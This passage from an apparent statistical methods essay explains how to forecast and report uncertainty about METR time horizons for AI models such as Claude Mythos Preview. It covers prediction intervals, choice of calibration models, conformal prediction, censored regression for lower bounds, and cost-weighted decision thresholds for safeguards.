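|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined capability score | 0.97 | 15.9 h | 17.3 h | 18.8 h |
| GPQA in percent | 0.92 | 5.4 h | 6.3 h | 7.4 h |
| GPQA in logits | 0.95 | 14.4 h | 16.9 h | 20.0 h |

Mythos Preview scored 94.5% on GPQA, only about 2 points above the previous best. With scores in percentages, both lines predict a horizon about half as long as the one METR measured for Opus 4.6. The improvement is much larger in logits, and using them nearly triples the forecast. Switching to variance-preserving transfer raises the GPQA forecasts by only about 17% on either scale.

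For Mythos Preview, the choice between least squares and variance-preserving transfer mattered less than the capability score, the calibration models and the shape of the curve. It would matter more with a weaker proxy. If the correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.97, with the same spread of scores and horizons, variance-preserving transfer would still predict 17.3 hours for Mythos Preview, but least squares would predict 9.6 and the inverted equation 36. Least squares would then have predicted a shorter horizon for Mythos Preview than METR had already measured for Opus 4.6.

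## How to report uncertainty about the highest scores

Using Donahue's 19 models, least squares predicts a time horizon of 15.9 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and variance-preserving transfer predicts 17.3 hours. An analyst can calculate a prediction interval from the same 19 pairs of scores to show whether a result of 10 or 30 hours would be surprising, which the two estimates alone don't show.

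### The prediction interval

Let $x_0$ be the new model's proxy score, $\hat y_0$ its least-squares prediction and $n$ the number of calibration models. The interval is

$$\hat y_0 \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}},\qquad s^2=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{n-2}.$$

The residual standard deviation, $s$, measures how far the calibration models scatter around the line. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. It is 1.74 for 19 models and a 90% interval, slightly more than the 1.64 from a normal distribution, because $s$ is an estimate.

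The 1 under the square root represents the new model's scatter around the line, which would remain even if the analyst knew the line exactly. The $1/n$ represents uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope. That last term is zero for an average model and grows with the square of the distance from the average, because an error in the slope shifts the line more at points farther from the average.

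In Donahue's data, $y$ is the natural logarithm of the horizon and $s$ is 0.41. Mythos Preview's capability score is 44 points above the average, so the terms under the root are 1, 0.05 and 0.16. The standard error of the prediction is therefore 0.45. Multiplying it by 1.74 gives 0.79, or a factor of 2.2 in hours, so the 90% interval runs from 7.3 to 35.0 hours.

The same calculation gives the probability of exceeding a given horizon. A horizon of 24 hours is 0.91 standard errors above the prediction, so the t distribution gives a 19% chance of exceeding it. The chance would be 16% if the line and the scatter were treated as exactly known.

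Donahue published a much narrower 90% range, 12.4 to 23.4 hours. He fitted the line 1,000 times, each time to a random 60% of the models, and took the middle 90% of the predictions. This shows how much the line moves when the calibration models change, but it leaves out the new model's scatter around the line. Dropping the 1 from the formula gives nearly the same range, 11.5 to 22.2 hours. That range would be reasonable for the average horizon of many models with Mythos Preview's capability score, but it is too narrow for a single model because scatter accounts for 82% of the prediction's variance.

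### Choosing the calibration models and the curve

The formula assumes that the analyst has picked the right models and curve. GPT-4, released in 2023, is the oldest of the 19 models. Its horizon is about three times what the line predicts, and it contributes 42% of the squared residuals. It therefore accounts for much of the width of the interval for a 2026 model.

Refitting the line to other plausible sets of models changes the answer a great deal.

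| Calibration models | Prediction | 90% interval | Chance of exceeding 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 15.9 h | 7.3–35.0 h | 19% |
| The 14 released since September 2024 | 16.4 h | 11.5–23.4 h | 4% |
| The eight Claude models | 27.0 h | 15.4–47.4 h | 65% |

An analyst with no strong reason to prefer one of the three probability distributions can average them. With equal weights, the 90% interval is about 9.5 to 40 hours and the chance of exceeding 24 hours is 29%. The weights are a judgement, so the separate results should appear next to the average.

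The same approach works for the shape of the curve, where Donahue's alternatives gave predictions from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The analyst calculates a distribution for each plausible curve and leaves out the others, such as the cubic that predicts shorter horizons for more capable models.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) provide independent evidence about the shape in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Seven of Donahue's 19 models have horizons in the flat region. That is a reason to trust the fit to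 newer models more, although its narrow interval is still valid only if the line continues beyond Opus 4.6.

The formula also treats the 19 models as independent, but ten come from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic and one from Google. The usual remedy is to resample whole developers instead of individual models. With three developers there are only ten different resamples, and one is Google's single model repeated three times, which can't determine a line. Leaving out one developer at a time is more informative here. Without Anthropic's models, the prediction for Mythos Preview falls to 13.4 hours.

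### Error in the new model's capability score

The residual scatter already includes ordinary error in the proxy, because the calibration models' scores contain it too. The prediction interval needs widening only if the new model's proxy score is less certain than theirs, which is common for record-breaking models. For example, Epoch AI's index gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 90% interval of 153.3 to 156.6. The interval for the newer and stronger Claude Fable 5 is about twice as wide, at 159.3 to 165.8.

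If Mythos Preview's score were as uncertain as Fable 5's, and the calibration models' scores as uncertain as Opus 4.6's, the extra uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score would be equivalent to an additional error with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. At Epoch AI's rate of 5 points per doubling of the horizon, that would widen the interval from 7.3–35.0 hours to about 6.6–39 hours. The increase is modest because independent errors add as squares and the residual scatter is already large.

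Resampling can do this without assuming a bell curve for the capability error. Epoch AI uses it to predict the next record on its index from the release date. It has 500 resampled versions of the index and fits a line to each one. Writing $a_d$, $b_d$ and $s_d$ for the intercept, slope and residual standard deviation in version $d$, the probability that the next record-setting model scores below $y$ at date $x$ is

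$$F(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500}F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{y-a_d-b_d x}{s_d}\right),$$

where $F_{\nu_d}$ is Student's t distribution with $\nu_d$ degrees of freedom. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this average form the 90% interval. An analyst could predict time horizons the same way by using capability scores in place of dates.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for 3 September 2026, calculated from data up to 1 September, was 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, scored 166. One success can't confirm that such intervals contain the actual score 90% of the time. The intervals are also slightly too narrow, because the method treats each fitted line as exact and omits the terms for $1/n$ and distance.

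### Intervals built from past errors

Another approach is to base the interval on the errors in earlier forecasts. The five published for models before Mythos Preview were typically off by a factor of about 1.55. Errors of that size would give a 90% interval of about 6.6 to 39 hours around 15.9 hours. This lends some support to the formula's interval, because the forecast errors reflect all sources of error, including bad capability scores. But there are only five forecasts, from two forecasters, and neither forecaster used Donahue's capability scores.

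Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a mathematical guarantee. The analyst fits a line to some models, uses it to predict others, and sorts the errors by size. Suppose there are nine held-out models. If the new model is interchangeable with them, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so there is only a one in ten chance that it is the largest. An interval as wide as the largest of the nine errors therefore contains the new score at least 90% of the time. In general, with $m$ held-out models and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the analyst uses the error with rank

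$$k=\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The scatter doesn't have to follow a bell curve, and the line doesn't even have to fit well. A poor line just produces a wide interval.

Having few models to test a line limits the coverage that its prediction interval can guarantee. The line fitted to Donahue's 13 models up to August 2025 can be tested on six later models, and six errors can guarantee at most 6/7 coverage, or 86%. That line predicts 14.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The largest of the six errors was a factor of 1.52, for Opus 4.6, so the 86% interval is 9.5 to 21.9 hours.

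Leaving out each of the 19 models in turn gives enough errors for a 90% interval, but without the exact guarantee, because each error comes from a slightly different fitted line. The 18th smallest error is a factor of 2.2, which gives an interval of 7.3 to 34.7 hours, almost the same as the formula's.

The guarantee fails when the new model isn't interchangeable with the old ones. Mythos Preview has a higher capability score than any of the 19 old models, and the largest error in the date hold-out was for the strongest model. If errors grow with capability, the true coverage is lower than 86% or 90%, and data from the old models can't show how much lower.

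This can happen with the two generations of models in the earlier worked example. With unlimited data from the older generation, a 90% conformal interval around that generation's least-squares line misses 5% of older models on each side. The same interval contains 85% of the newer models' scores, with 14% above it and only 1% below. An official worried about unexpectedly capable models would therefore be surprised nearly three times as often as the intended 5%.

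If a new model's proxy scores differ from those of the calibration models but the relation between proxy and target is unchanged, the analyst can correct the interval by giving more weight to errors on calibration models that resemble the new one. This doesn't work for a record-breaking model, because no calibration models have scores that high. Until some do, the analyst can only widen the interval by judgement and say so.

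### How uncertain METR's own figures are

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then the tasks, then the model's attempts. The intervals show how much a model's time horizon would change with a different selection of similar tasks, often by a factor of two in either direction. On the original suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the time-horizon study's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. When METR remeasured 14 models on the larger suite, most of the new estimates were within the old intervals, according to its announcement.

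Most of this error seems to be shared between models. For the 14 newer models in Donahue's data, METR's intervals correspond to a typical standard error of about 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, but the horizons scatter around the fitted line by only 0.17. That would be very unlikely if the errors were independent. A set of tasks that happens to be easy or hard for one model will usually be so for the others, which shifts all the horizons together and leaves their scatter around the line unchanged. A forecast can therefore predict METR's published figure more precisely than that figure measures the model's true horizon, so a report should state which of the two it is forecasting.

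METR's interval doesn't cover every choice in the analysis. METR tried several alternatives on Opus 4.6, whose published horizon is 12.0 hours.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7.2 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human task times | 7.6 h |

Counting the short tasks as successes raises the model's success rate but shortens its horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve much flatter, which moves the point where it falls to 50% later. Leaving out the public tasks matters because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on five of them, which came from a set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

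The adjustment for human times is the least certain. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of 3 of the true task length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The times for the tasks listed as longest are probably too high on average, just as the model with the highest proxy score probably had good luck. METR simulated adding more error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. But adding errors as large as those METR thinks already exist increased Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, so the extrapolated 7.6 hours is only a rough guide. The times for 29% of all tasks, and for a larger share of the long ones, are expert estimates. In a comment on *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, a statistician who works with METR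 says that only about five of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who completed them.

All three alternatives in the table are below the published figure but within its interval of 5.3 to 65.8 hours. An analyst forecasting the true horizon, rather than METR's next published number, should probably lower the forecast as well as widen its interval.

METR's published numbers can also change after a forecast. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistaken penalty on the slope of each model's curve, which had made the curves too flat and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. A line fitted to the uncorrected horizons would have been too steep at the top. Every forecast should therefore give the date of its METR data and the version of the task suite.

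### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

An 80% horizon can refer to a typical task of a given length or to a random one. Suppose three kinds of one-hour task are equally common, and a model succeeds on 99%, 80% and 10% of attempts at them. Its 80% horizon is one hour by the typical-task definition, because it succeeds 80% of the time on the middle kind. The horizon is shorter by the random-task definition, which statisticians call marginal, because the model's average success rate over all three kinds is only 63%. The two definitions give the same 50% horizon if difficulty varies symmetrically.

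The reanalysis put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's original figure of about 15 minutes. Its author first thought that METR measured the horizon for typical tasks, but withdrew the claim after METR staff replied that their method is closer to measuring the horizon for random tasks, because they fit each curve to all tasks regardless of difficulty.

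The size of the gap is still disputed. The statistician's Bayesian analysis, which also used the marginal definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspects the much shorter horizons come from treating errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Someone deciding whether to give a model an hour-long task would want the marginal figure. The right definition for a forecast that will be checked against METR's results is whatever METR's curve produces.

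### When to report only a lower bound

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. If a model solves more than half of the longest ones, its success rate never falls to 50% within the suite, so its estimated horizon depends on extrapolating the logistic curve beyond the longest tasks. Horizons of 20 and 40 hours could fit the results almost equally well. A single number is then misleading, and a lower bound is better, such as METR's "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview. The same applies to the capability score of a model that is close to perfect on every benchmark.

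Lower bounds need careful handling in later fits. An analyst who entered Mythos Preview's horizon as exactly 16 hours would record an error of less than 1% for the least-squares line, when the real error could be very large. Dropping the model would also be a mistake, because leaving out models with high target scores flattens the line. A censored regression uses the information correctly. For an ordinary model, it looks for a line that makes the measured horizon likely. For a model with a lower bound, it uses the probability of any horizon above that bound:

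$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 16-\hat y}{\sigma}\right),$$

with horizons in hours and $\sigma$ for the scatter around the line. The 19-model forecast gave a result of at least 16 hours a probability of about 50%, so METR's result neither supports nor contradicts it strongly.

One alternative is to forecast the 80% horizon. Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview had reached the limit of METR's suite only at 50% success, with plenty of room left at 80%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about 3 hours is well within the suite's range. But METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from one two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. Better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

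Longer tasks would remove the ceiling but may also measure something different. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A line fitted to tasks that a program can check may not predict results on work like that.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

A safety team that underestimates a model may release it with weak safeguards, while overestimating it may only delay the release. If one mistake is worse than the other, the middle of the range of predicted scores is the wrong number to plan for.

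Suppose each hour of underestimation costs $c_u$ and each hour of overestimation costs $c_o$. Raising the planning figure by one hour saves $c_u$ if the true horizon is higher and wastes $c_o$ if it is lower. The best figure is the point where these balance, which is the quantile

$$q=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

If underestimating the horizon is nine times as bad as overestimating it, $q$ is 0.9 and the team should plan for the 90th percentile, which is 29 hours in the 19-model forecast for Mythos Preview. The percentile would be the same if the team measured errors in doublings of the horizon instead of hours.

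Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting, such as whether to require stricter safeguards above 24 hours. The team then needs the exceedance probability, $p$. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a model above the threshold and $C_f$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards. The expected cost of doing nothing is $pC_m$, and the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)C_f$, so the team should act if

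$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If unnecessary safeguards cost $1 million and a missed model costs $9 million, the team should add safeguards when the probability of exceeding 24 hours is above 10%. The 19-model fit gives a probability of 19%, so the team should add them. A team that only compared the prediction with 24 hours would not, because both the least-squares prediction (15.9 hours) and the variance-preserving transfer prediction (17.3 hours) are below 24.

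The choice of calibration models can reverse the decision. Calibrating on the 14 newer models gives a probability of 4%, below the 10% cutoff, while calibrating on the eight Claude models gives 65%. Neither the 19-model nor the 14-model fit would justify acting if a miss were less than about 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and both would if it were more than about 24 times as bad. The team should decide how bad each error is before seeing the forecast, so that it can't adjust those judgments to get the answer it wants.

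### A sample report

An analyst could have published the forecast below when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, then added the last row after METR's test.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | What 50% time horizon will METR publish for Claude Mythos Preview on Time Horizon 1.1? |
| Data | 19 models with capability scores from developers' published results; METR horizons as of 21 March 2026 |
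| Method | Straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, fitted by least squares |
| Prediction for this model | 15.9 hours |
| Variance-preserving line | 17.3 hours, for comparison; this is the 57th percentile of the forecast |
| 90% prediction interval | 7.3 to 35.0 hours |
| Chance of exceeding 24 hours | 19% |
| Other calibration models | The 14 newest: 11.5 to 23.4 hours, 4% chance of exceeding 24. Claude models only: 15.4 to 47.4 hours, 65% chance |
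| Not included in the interval | Extra error in Mythos Preview's capability score; a different relation above Opus 4.6; errors in METR's task times that affect all models |
| Test record | Lines fitted to models up to August 2025 missed the next six horizons by 15% on average (variance-preserving: 14%). Least squares predicted 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6, the strongest of the six, and METR measured 12.0 |
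| Limit of the test | METR has few very long tasks and may be able to report only a lower bound |
| Result, added 8 May 2026 | At least 16 hours, for an early version of the model; the forecast gave this about a 50% chance |
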